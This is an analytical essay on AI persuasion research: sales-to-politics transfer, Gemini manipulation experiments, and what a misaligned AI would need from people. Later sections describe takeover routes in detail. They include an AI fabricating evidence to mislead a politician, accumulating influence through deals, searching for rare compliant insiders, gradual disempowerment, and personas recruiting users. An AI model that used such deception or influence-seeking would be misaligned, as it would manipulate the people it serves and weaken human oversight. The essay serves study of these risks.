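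In the second experiment, different people made the two requests. The large one was to put up a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17 percent of people agreed when they had received no earlier request, compared with 76 percent of those who had earlier been asked to display a small sign about safe driving. Each group had only about two dozen people. Macmillan Learning points out that the second figure includes everyone who received the small request, whether or not they accepted it, so it is somewhat unclear whether agreeing to the first request or merely hearing it caused the later agreement.

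The usual explanation is that people infer what they are like from what they do. A woman who has put up a small sign begins to see herself as someone who supports road safety, and refusing should have the opposite effect. *To comply or not comply* (1975) found this pattern when researchers asked people to answer a 30-question survey. About 52 percent agreed after a small first request, compared with 33 percent with no first request and 22 percent after a large first request, which most people presumably turned down.

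Later research made the technique look much weaker. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. That is roughly the difference between 42 and 58 percent of people agreeing. The explanation for the technique implies that a more demanding first act should have a larger effect, but the meta-analysis found no such relationship.

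The technique also worked only for requests that served some good cause. This fits a field experiment by Reingen and Kernan (1979), in which a small first request did not significantly affect whether people agreed to a commercial request for information. A seller who has persuaded someone to take a free trial may have other ways to keep the customer, but probably can't rely much on the customer feeling personally committed to the product.

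Another theory is that small acts reduce later effort. Someone who has worn a ribbon may feel that she has done enough. Critics of online activism call this slacktivism. Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022), in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, suspected that both effects occur, depending on the motive. They ran three studies on blood donation. Before making any request, they had some participants read a story about helping an old person, to make them think of others, and the rest read one about impressing a job interviewer.

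On a Swiss campus, people who had read the story about helping were more likely to volunteer for a donation campaign if they had just accepted a badge supporting it. A week later, 68 percent of those who had accepted a badge said they hadn't worn it. An online study that replaced the badge with writing a slogan found no effect on intentions to give blood. In the third study, people reported whether they had gone to a real blood drive. Writing a slogan made no clear difference after the story about helping and seemed to make people less likely to go after the job interview story, though the second estimate was extremely imprecise. Across the three studies, accepting a badge or writing a slogan had an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations with the helpful motive and −0.26 with the image-conscious one, but neither average is clearly different from zero.

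Organizers have had some success with escalation. Karpf describes how the American campaign group MoveOn began in the 1990s with an online petition about the impeachment of Bill Clinton. Congress ignored it, but the 500,000 signers had left their email addresses, and the founders treated them as members and kept proposing a next step. This may have worked mainly because some of the signers would do much more if asked. Their signatures identified them as sympathetic and made them reachable, whether or not signing changed how they saw themselves. The British petitions also collected email addresses, so an AI that gets signatures is building the same kind of list.

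The AI experiments give escalation only weak support. Leading people step by step towards a pledge raised signing by 20.6 points, about 1 point more than the average for all eight strategies. The steps were statements within one conversation, and they led only to a signature. The donation study comes closer to a real test, because the researchers offered participants another £1 to keep or give away about four and a half months later. If the first gift had made people feel committed to Save the Children, those who had talked with the AI should have given more the second time. They gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' group (margin of error ±3.6 pence), and neither group differed detectably from people who had only the unrelated chat. The study could have missed a modest effect, since many people in every group may have given something the first time. The second request was also no larger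 than the first and came months later, whereas a persuader who wanted to escalate would probably ask for slightly more the following week.

### Costly and disloyal acts

Giving blood is the most demanding act in any of these studies, and a small first step had no clear benefit there. None of the studies asked anyone to risk a job, break a rule, give up a large sum or act against a friend or an employer. The existing results offer only limited evidence about such acts, and researchers would have trouble getting permission for experiments that test them.

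Suppose that a conversation raises signing from 30 to 50 percent, and that a more demanding act has a higher threshold on the same bell curve. The same push would then raise the share of people who perform that act from 1 in 1,000 to about 5 in 1,000. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would probably miss the difference, but a persuader talking to a million people would prompt about 4,000 more to act.

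That estimate probably overstates how many people a persuader could get to act. It assumes that how demanding an act is affects only how many people do it, and the evidence from Kaiser and Schultz doesn't cover acts this rare. People who agree to sign a petition mostly think the cause is good, and the foot-in-the-door technique seems to work only for good causes. If a chatbot asks an employee to copy confidential files, she has an obvious reason to wonder what they are for, and the longer it presses her, the more likely she may be to report the chatbot.

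## Whether skill at selling carries over to beliefs and loyalties

An AI that gets people to buy books or sign petitions may have learned something that works only on people who are nearly ready to act, or something that would also help it persuade a voter with entrenched views on gun control. The claim that sales skill "carries over" to politics could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

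| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The same technique works on shoppers and voters | Experiments that try the technique on both and compare each with a control group |
| Training a model to sell makes it better at political persuasion | A test of the same model on political views before and after sales training |
| A model's sales results predict its political results | Measurements of many models on both tasks |

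One of these claims can be true without the others. Flattery might work on both shoppers and voters, but a model that already flatters well would gain nothing from practising it on shoppers. Sales results could predict political results even if sales training taught models nothing useful for political persuasion, because more capable models may be better at both. Sales training could also make every model slightly better at political persuasion while sales results remained a poor predictor of which model was best at it.

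Some techniques probably work on both purchases and political beliefs. Good reasons, for example, help to sell razors and to change views on policy. Other techniques depend on the setting. The eBook chatbots made rival books sound dull, which is harder to do with a rival candidate the voter has known about for years. In the petition experiments, facts were good at changing attitudes but poor at getting signatures, so the best technique can depend on the aim even when the subject is the same.

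### Public policy, finance and health

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the broadest comparison of one persuader across topics. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each of three topics in each of the UK, the US and India.

In the public policy studies, participants considered a national issue, such as whether India should replace its farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one of which worked better but had more risks.

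About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a secret goal of moving them towards one option. For half of these people, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

The researchers then asked participants to sign a petition or talk to a financial or health adviser. The second request was to donate part of their bonus, stake a small extra bonus on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. The percentages below come from the counts Akbulut and colleagues report. In each pair, the first figure is for the cards and the second is for Gemini with instructions to manipulate.

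| Result | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 31% → 49% | 35% → 65% | 46% → 55% |
| Became much surer of their side | 47% → 56% | 17% → 49% | 58% → 59% |
| Agreed to the petition or adviser | 34% → 40% | 17% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Gave up or staked money | 12% → 15% | 52% → 62% | 10% → 11% |

(The first row covers people who started on the opposite side from the one that Gemini or the cards favoured. The second covers everyone else.)

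Gemini did better than the cards on both measures of belief in public policy and finance, but in health it did better only at getting people to switch sides. Among the requests to act, only the petition and the investment showed a reliable increase. A large effect on belief didn't guarantee an effect on every action. In finance, Gemini nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds but hardly increased the number who wanted to see an adviser.

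The gap between belief and action also varied by country. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and US to agree to the requests about policy and health, although fewer of them became much surer of their view on either subject.

By these figures, Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but that ranking partly reflects how well the cards worked. The health cards, which contained reviews supposedly written by other users, worked very well. Few people became much surer after reading the finance cards, which gave analysts' views. On its own, Gemini did better in health, where 59 percent of people became much surer of their side after talking with it, than in finance, where 49 percent did.

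*Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research (King, 2026), concludes that "success in one domain does not predict success in another". This is right if it means that we can't infer the size of Gemini's effect on policy views from its effect on investments. But Gemini was the only model in these studies, so they can't show whether a model that beats its rivals in finance would also beat them in policy. Finding that out would require testing many models, just as we would need many pupils' marks to learn whether pupils who are good at maths tend to be good at French.

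None of the three subjects is a cheap habitual purchase. The supplements come closest, but they are fictional, so nobody has a usual brand, and people who worry about side effects have a reason to think carefully. The studies weren't designed to test deeply held beliefs either. King says that the company is still exploring how to test these ethically, and suggests that people might be easier to influence when discussing them. Research on attitude strength suggests they would be harder to influence.

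### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to count uses of eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. Gemini used at least one tactic in 30 percent of its replies when told to manipulate and in 9 percent otherwise. Yet the two versions had about the same effect. Among people who started on the other side, 49 percent switched after talking to the version told to manipulate and 46 percent after talking to the other version, a difference that could be due to chance.

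One possible reason is that both versions argued for the same option and could offer much of the same information, which may account for most of the persuasion. Some tactics may also put people off. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end in a change of belief. Those in which Gemini blamed some other group, or cast doubt on sources such as the media, were more likely to. None of the tactics was clearly linked to what people did.

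These links may not be causal. Gemini may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are. Random errors in counting the tactics also make real links harder to detect. The model that counted them was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but its labels matched those of human raters on only 57 percent of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

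The instruction to manipulate made more difference in health and finance than in policy. In health, it raised the share of people who switched sides from 41 to 55 percent, and in finance it raised the share who became much surer from 42 to 49 percent. Manipulation seems to work on some subjects and not others, but we can't be sure, because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. The difference in health may have arisen because the more honest version of Gemini was uninformative. Participants rated its knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version and over 4 for both versions in finance and policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

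### Training on clicks and simulated votes

To find out whether sales training improves political persuasion, we first need to know that the training works. In Meta's ten-week test on Facebook in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave about 35,000 American advertisers one of two ad-writing models, either one trained on clicks or one that had only learned to imitate selected ads. The click rate was 6.7 percent higher for advertisers with the click-trained model, at about 3.3 percent of viewings compared with 3.1 percent. The true relative increase could plausibly be anything from under 1 percent to about 13 percent.

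More persuasive writing may not explain all of the increase in click rate. Advertisers could edit or ignore the model's suggestions, and those with the click-trained model created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so having more versions could raise the click rate by itself. A higher click rate also doesn't show how well the model would persuade a voter.

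In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, for politics as well as sales. The models described products, wrote campaign statements for candidates and wrote social media posts about the news. Each time, a model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event. An audience of 20 characters, all played by a language model, chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the winning messages. In a second method, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

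With the second method, Llama's product descriptions won about 56 percent of contests against those of the untrained model, and its campaign statements won about 55 percent. Qwen improved slightly at campaign statements and hardly at all at sales. El and Zou tested only Llama's product descriptions on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. The closeness of this figure to the simulated one is some reason to trust the simulation for product descriptions. But the people only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and no real voters read the campaign statements.

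Nobody in the simulation had to change sides, because both campaign statements promoted the same candidate. The training therefore rewarded writing a more appealing statement, whether or not it would win over an opponent. El and Zou also compared each trained model with its untrained version on the task it had been trained for, so the results don't show how a model trained to sell would do in an election.

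Training for sales and training for elections had a similar side effect. Llama's product descriptions misrepresented the product slightly more often (2.6 percent of the time, up from 2.3), and disinformation in its campaign statements rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. Since El and Zou trained separately for each task, this could mean that both tasks encourage misleading claims, rather than that training on one leads to misleading claims in the other. The rise in election disinformation mostly disappeared when they described the simulated voters by age, income and similar facts instead of with short biographies.

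*A Thousand Faces* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one model tried to persuade listeners played by other models on subjects in nine areas. With the same method of persuasion, its success rate ranged from 33 to 62 percent across the areas when GPT-5-nano played the listeners, and from 7 to 12 percent when a Qwen model did. The success rate depended more on which model played the listeners than on the subject, so a model trained on one simulated audience may just be learning that audience's weaknesses.

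### The nearest things to a direct test

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would mean training a model on sales and comparing its effect on real people's political views before and after that training.

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, came fairly close to testing this. They collected 1.57 million pairs of tweets from company accounts. In most pairs, the same account had posted similar messages within 45 days, and one had received more likes. They trained a small model on such pairs and report that its skill transferred well to websites, debates and argumentation. This supports the idea that a model can learn something about argument in general from marketing. But the tweets were compared by likes rather than purchases, and doing well at a debating task doesn't show that a model can change a voter's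 mind.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on general persuasive arguments rather than sales data. They had it write about ten political issues, such as whether to keep the penny and whether to add judges to the Supreme Court. Among 835 Americans, its texts changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the same model without this training.

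The comparison may overstate how much the training helped. To stop the model refusing, Dalmiere and colleagues had first trained it on conspiracy websites. The gain is measured against that version, which may have been unusually unconvincing. They also chose the issues because people had readily changed their minds about them in earlier research. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, which is odd because its messages changed attitudes to immigration in another experiment.

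Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied how training changes models' behavior, without measuring the models' effect on people. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they trained small models to convince a simulated juror in historical criminal trials. Against a juror who started out doubtful, the models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six. They also invented more when they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat differently, tasks they hadn't trained on. So a tactic spread from arguing about guilt to selling houses, the opposite of the direction people worry about. This doesn't show whether the models also became better at selling houses.

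Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a small model on truthful arguments about harmless topics. They then gave it simulated users who doubted various claims, without asking it to persuade them. It argued for conspiracy theories 59 percent of the time, up from 23 percent before training. On controversial subjects like abortion, the rate barely changed, from 78 to 77 percent. The training made the model more willing to argue in some areas, but not necessarily better at persuading.

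In these experiments, training models on one kind of persuasion often changed what they did in another, so some transfer from sales to politics is plausible. The experiments provide little evidence about how large the effect on real voters would be, and none about whether it would extend to loyalties.

### What a sales signal teaches

Suppose that 2 percent of the people who see a sales pitch buy the product, and a company wants to know whether a new pitch raises this to 2.1 percent. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

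n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

To detect a rise in the purchase rate from 2 percent with the old pitch to 2.1 percent with a new one, the company needs about 314,000 people per group (16 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.001²). The factor of 16 gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level. A large online seller can find that many people and have the result within days.

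Suppose that 0.1 percent of people would change a certain loyalty within a year. Detecting the same 5 percent relative increase, to 0.105 percent, would take 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.00005², or about 6.4 million people per group, and a year's wait. The persuader would also have to find out who changed, since most people do nothing that gets recorded when they stop trusting a newspaper or feeling like a Democrat. Both starting rates are assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. When an outcome is 20 times rarer, detecting the same relative change takes about 20 times as many people.

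Training a model doesn't require a separate test of this size for every message. Jiang and colleagues pooled comparisons from many ads, and a model can learn from thousands of unreliable results if their errors mostly cancel out. But data on loyalty would still be much sparser, and the model would be a year old by the time they arrived. Even purchase data are sparse enough that *RELATE* includes a method for working out which parts of an ad deserve credit when feedback is rare and late.

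A persuader could avoid the problem by measuring attitudes instead. For averages, the equivalent rule is n = 16 ÷ d², where n is the number of people per group and d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 people per group, who can answer as soon as the conversation ends. Hackenburg and colleagues used such immediate feedback to train models on political conversations, so someone who wanted a political persuader wouldn't need to start with sales data. But the training would reward quick changes in survey answers, and most of those changes seem to fade within months.

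By the same arithmetic, a direct test of transfer would probably be fairly cheap. Suppose sales training added 2 points to a model's effect on a 0–100 scale, and people's answers typically differed by 17 points from what their earlier answers predict, as they did in the Canadian and Polish election experiments. The added effect would be 2 ÷ 17, or 0.12 standard deviations, and a study would need about 1,200 people per group to detect it.

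Training on sales data also rewards a model for concentrating on people who are nearly indifferent. Suppose 100 of a shop's visitors are undecided and 900 are loyal to a rival brand. One pitch gets 20 of the undecided visitors to buy and has no effect on anyone else. Another gets only 10 of them to buy but halves the 900's attachment to the rival. Training would favour the first pitch because it makes twice as many sales, even though only the second weakens anyone's loyalty to the rival. To correct this, the company would have to follow the 900 until some of them switched, and work out which pitch had persuaded them.

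### Expensive goods and subscribers

Selling detergent is unlike much of the work salespeople do. Someone who sells cars, mortgages or business software may talk to the same customer for weeks. The customer has a lot to lose, suspects that the seller is hiding something and may have bought from a rival for years. A good seller finds out what worries the customer, builds some trust and judges when to ask for a decision. A friend who wants to change the gun-control voter's mind needs much the same abilities. If sales training teaches a model to read people, and not just which phrases sell detergent, the skill could well carry over.

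Subscriptions also weaken the argument from sample size. If 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month (again an assumed rate), a company needs about 122,000 people per group to detect a fall to 4.75 percent, and it gets the result in a month. It can then follow the same people for years. A model trained on these data would learn what keeps people subscribed, which is much closer to loyalty than a single purchase.

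This is a good reason not to dismiss the idea that selling skill carries over, but keeping a subscriber is more like holding on to a party's existing supporters than winning over its opponents. Subscribers may also stay because they forget to cancel or can't find the page for it. Selling an expensive item, such as a car, to a rival's customer is more like changing a loyalty, but a dealer who sells 500 cars a year has only 500 successes to learn from. The car buyer should also be more open to strong evidence than someone whose values are at stake.

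*PersuaRL* (2026) describes a system trained to sell motor insurance, a more involving purchase than detergent. The system learns which of several specialist components to use as the conversation goes on. The researchers also tested it on a negotiation benchmark, where it had to handle resistance and trade-offs, but they say they weren't trying to show that its persuasive skill was general. They acknowledge that what it learned depended on rewards specific to insurance.

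Skill at reading people may not be what makes AI persuasive in politics. In the large British experiments, facts and evidence helped considerably more than information about the person. A model that became very good at detecting a customer's mood might therefore gain little from that skill in a short political conversation. But the participants had no history with the model, so the experiments don't show how much the skill would help an assistant that someone had trusted for a year.

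## What a misaligned AI would need people to do

People may be more open to influence from an assistant they have trusted for a year, but the danger depends on what the assistant would use that influence for. Accounts of how a misaligned AI could escape human control depend on many kinds of human action, most of which don't require changing the mind of anyone as committed as the gun-control voter.

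### From approving a request to not objecting

| What the AI needs | Cost to the person | Threat to identity | People needed | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a routine request, or a small paid task | Usually a few minutes | None | One or a few each time | eBook choices, petitions, small donations |
| Acceptance of advice on something the person has no fixed view on | Little at the time | Little | A few, if they make important decisions | Investment choices, weak political opinions |
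| Serious rule-breaking | Job, friends or freedom | High | A handful in the right positions | Nothing close |
| Active support | Time, money and reputation | High for opponents, low for people who already agree | Thousands or millions | Experiments on candidates, mobilization |
| Failure to object | Nothing at the time | None | Most of those who could stop it | The gap between attitudes and actions |

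These are judgements about typical cases, and someone could still lose their job over a small paid task if it breaks their employer's rules. The evidence is best for the actions that demand the least from people. AI can get people to sign petitions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that it can also get them to give small sums to charity. An AI with money could also pay people to do small tasks, which takes no more persuasion than ordinary hiring.

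Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that superhuman persuasion is key to many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Linch's broad definition of persuasion excludes crude threats and simple payment, but includes lies, misleading selections of true facts, and changes in what people expect others to do. For example, a general who opposes a coup might go along with it if he wrongly thinks all the other generals support it. If enough generals make the same mistake, the coup will have their support even though they still dislike it.

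With a definition this broad, almost any AI that depended on people would need persuasion, so the claim is quite plausible. But it doesn't imply that the AI would need to change strong beliefs. In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. An AI that could do its own research would probably need less from people.

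### Advisers people have good reason to trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues against imagining the AI as a salesman, because it will usually be in people's interest to believe a very capable AI. In the post's example, a politician dismissed an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spent hours helping the politician recover from the scandal.

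Later, the AI tells the politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. The claim is false, but a think tank report and many emails seem to support it, because the AI has fabricated some of this evidence and promoted the rest. When he asks for evidence against the claim, the AI shows him the weakest it can find. Many of its earlier surprising claims were true, so he has no special reason to doubt this one. Checking everything would also make him slower than rivals who trust their AI.

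The post assumes an AI that can outperform people at every job they do remotely and is trying hard to deceive them. According to the post, such an AI probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to. The example involves harder persuasion than necessary, because the politician's trust in his longtime adviser is a form of loyalty. He would probably need much less convincing about which of two unfamiliar contractors to hire.

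People already accept some false information from AI when nobody is trying to persuade them. One comment on the post mentions a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match. AI had made up part of their evidence, an earlier visit by the team. The police may have favoured a ban anyway, but they don't seem to have verified the claim, which was easy to check.

Another commenter thinks the post exaggerates the danger. Technical experts who advise politicians often overstate the threats in their own field or have political biases. They have some influence but aren't extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events become so hard to follow that leaders have to defer to AI on nearly everything. The commenter also asks what catastrophic idea an AI could convince people of that human advisers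 wouldn't have convinced them of anyway.

The author replied that a human adviser can rarely influence many decision makers at once, and that politicians have usually done most of the important thinking themselves. An AI that summarized documents and conversations for a whole government would have much more control over what people knew. The author thought that many smaller decisions could add up to a catastrophe, and did not have a single catastrophic decision in mind.

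By the end, the author and the critic mostly disagreed about how capable the AI would be and what to call the problem. The critic accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI that was much better at strategy than they were, but didn't think "persuasion" was the right word for this. The author agreed that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive. If they are right, sales figures are a poor guide to the danger. An AI could earn this kind of trust through years of good advice, even if it had never learned to sell anything and did badly in a ten-minute debate.

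### Deals that benefit both sides

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) thinks the easiest way to get someone to do something is to make it in their interest. The persuader can then use true evidence and doesn't have to change anyone's values. Binder compares this to a trader who buys shares from sellers and sells them to buyers, keeping a small profit each time. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange exchanges between them and gain influence from each one.

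Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job came with almost no formal authority. Many senators sat on committees they didn't much want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable, persuaded senators to swap, and expected favours in return. He became extremely powerful even though many senators disliked and distrusted him, so he evidently didn't need to change their attitude towards him.

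An AI could do this with far more people than Johnson could keep track of. This is dangerous because everyone may accept the AI's offers even if they would all prefer it to have less power. Suppose it offers 100 people a deal worth $1,000 each, and every deal gives it influence that eventually costs each of the 100 people $50. Anyone who accepts is $950 better off than if they had refused, whatever the others do. But if all 100 accept, each gains $1,000 and loses $5,000.

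Binder considers whether competition between AIs could prevent this, since rival AIs would have to make better offers. People might also have their own AI to compare the offers. However, an AI with a small advantage could use its gains to find even better deals and pull further ahead.

This account of how an AI could gain influence is convincing for ordinary transactions, where people can behave much like low-involvement shoppers. It is less convincing for serious rule-breaking, because the AI would have to offer people enough to outweigh the risk of prison. Such an offer would also give them a reason to ask who benefits from it.

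### One person in a thousand

Most persuasion experiments report an average, which can be a bad guide to danger when the AI needs only one person to agree. Suppose an AI asks 1,000 people to do something serious, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all refuse is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 63 percent.

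In an election with 1,000 voters, the same success rate would change about one vote, which would rarely matter. A persuader has to persuade many people to win a typical election, so the average effect is close to what we want to know. For an action that needs one well-placed person, we learn little from the average, and the number of unusually willing people matters much more.

Ordinary experiments are too small to rule out rates this low. If a study asked 1,000 people and all of them refused, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, an AI that asked another 1,000 people would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one who agreed. The 0.1 percent in the example is an assumption, and the real rate could be far lower for most serious requests.

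The calculation also assumes that people's answers are independent. People in the same organization have the same training and hear the same warnings, so a request that seems absurd to one of them will probably seem absurd to the rest. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that nobody would agree to a request, and a 10 percent chance that each person would have a 1 percent chance of agreeing. Each person's overall chance of agreeing is still 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people agrees falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

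Differences between people have the opposite effect. If one person has a 50 percent chance of agreeing and the other 999 have a 0.05 percent chance each, the average is again 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one agrees rises to about 70 percent. People can also influence each other. Someone who knows that colleagues have refused will find it easier to refuse, while the generals in Linch's example become more likely to join as they come to believe others have joined.

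The calculation leaves out people who refuse and then tell someone. Suppose the AI asks the 1,000 people one at a time, and the first report ends the attempt.

| Share of refusers who report the request | Chance that someone agrees before anyone reports |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 0.1% | 43% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |

Even a modest tendency to report makes a big difference, because the AI faces about a thousand refusals for each agreement. The table is probably too optimistic in one respect, since an organization may ignore the first report or take weeks to act on it. But it leaves out people who agree and then have second thoughts, and they would help the organization.

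People are less likely to report a request that looks routine, so reporting gives less protection against such requests. But some people look closely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which an AI agent pressed the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer spotted it and refused.

### Support from many people

An AI trying to get a law passed or a friendly government elected would need many people's help, and would first have to get their attention, which AI has mostly failed to do outside experiments. It might not have to change their minds, though, because many people already want faster economic growth, cheaper medicine or a victory for their own party, and the AI could support whichever of these goals suited it.

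Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has suggested that people may even use persuasion tools on themselves. Plenty of people might like to become more faithful to an ideology they already hold, though hardly anyone would choose to be persuaded of something they find repellent. Kokotajlo thinks effects of a few percentage points could have a big impact on society. Since nobody's worldview is entirely correct, everyone who used such a tool would also strengthen some of their mistaken beliefs.

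If the gun-control voter used one, he might become more firmly opposed to gun laws, and his club would approve. Most of the reasons he is hard to persuade wouldn't apply, because he would be moving in the direction he already leans. But this needn't serve any AI's goals, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that it is an unusual case of what people mean by AI takeover.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 essay about how persuasive an AI would have to be to gain power, describes an AI that leaves most of the persuading to people. The AI finds several ambitious individuals, helps all of them, and gives more help to those who make progress. The essay points out that Lenin and Napoleon gained enormous power without superhuman abilities.

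The essay also discusses two objections. One is that people adapt, so a society that notices an unusual attempt to gain power will resist it. The other is that successful dictators were lucky to live through a war or a crisis. The essay replies that an AI could also wait for a crisis, and that supporting many people at once would make it less dependent on luck.

That may be true, but each extra person could also fail publicly or talk. Famous dictators are a misleading sample too, because most people with the same ambitions got nowhere, as the essay admits. The examples show that human persuasion can be enough in the right circumstances, but it is much harder to say how often an AI could find or create those circumstances.

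### Losing influence without being persuaded

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without an AI persuading anyone. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the US, about 60 percent of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output.

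If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. A company might replace its accountants with AI because a rival has cut costs that way, then let AI choose its suppliers because AI decides faster. Each step makes sense for the company, and a company that refused might go out of business. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People could still vote and complain, but they would have less bargaining power.

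Kulveit and colleagues think public objections may not be enough to stop these changes, because the changes reinforce each other. For example, voters might ask the government to protect jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of those profits to influence the government and public opinion.

In this account, nobody has to be disloyal or believe anything false, and the AI doesn't have to be misaligned. Systems that do exactly what their developers intend could have the same effect. Someone who sees the danger may do nothing because objecting takes effort and one objection hardly matters, much like a person who supports a petition but never signs it.

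*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a similar world with misaligned AI in it. AI systems write most of the code, run factories and investment firms, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Christiano thinks that if all these systems wanted to take power from people, they would probably succeed. In 2023 he thought people would probably be fine if every deep learning system turned against them at once, but AI does far more now.

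Persuasion plays only a small part in Christiano's story. AI systems trained to get good ratings may learn to flatter or deceive the people who rate them, but by the time of the takeover, people have already handed over control for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs. Persuasion could still help an AI if people started to take control back, since it might only have to convince them to wait.

### Attachment to an AI

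If people became loyal to an AI itself, they might sacrifice much more on its behalf and would be less likely to report its requests. Some people have lasting attachments to particular AI models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and didn't reverse the decision, despite more protests.

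Some protesters haven't given up. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a proposal one of them published in October 2026. The protester asks OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so that people could run it without the company.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27 percent expressed a personal attachment, for example by describing GPT-4o as a friend, and about 13 percent said the writer depended on it for work. Posts that clearly complained about losing a choice were about twice as likely as the others to make demands about users' rights, but not reliably more likely to express grief or attachment. So part of the protest was about how OpenAI had treated its customers.

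Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered eight months and 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts. Using a language model to classify the posts, Wu found that about 40 percent of the usable ones gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Among these, the most common reasons were:

| Reason | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
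| The model's style or the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |

(Posts could give two reasons.)

People who post under a campaign's hashtag are presumably more attached than most users and may exaggerate for effect. Still, judging by these figures, their attachment resembles other loyalties. It lasted for months, and alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3 percent of usable posts.

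In China, the attachments were often romantic. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) describes how at least two large platforms removed the companions that users had created when new rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026. Some users complained to the platforms or sued them. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, used to message her companion after finishing work at nearly one in the morning. A month after losing it, she was so distracted that she cut her hand without noticing, but she neither complained nor sued because she thought it was pointless to fight a big company.

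Other reports concern people who promote an AI's cause. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes "personas", characters that a chatbot takes on over many conversations. These personas convince users to serve the persona's interests, for example by helping to create more personas and sharing the personas' texts, which are often about spirals. Lopez regards most cases as parasitic and some as harmless, and says psychosis is the exception. According to Gizmodo, Lopez found that these personas can appear in almost any chatbot, but only GPT-4o produced them without prompting.

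The personas could spread in a way that looks like an AI recruiting followers even if no AI has that goal. If chatbots produce thousands of different characters and users copy the texts they like, the characters copied most will become common. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, discusses what else we should observe if the personas behave like parasites. Some people may share the texts because they enjoy them as a kind of art. Lopez's cases come from people who were already spreading the material, so they can't show how often a persona tries to recruit someone and fails.

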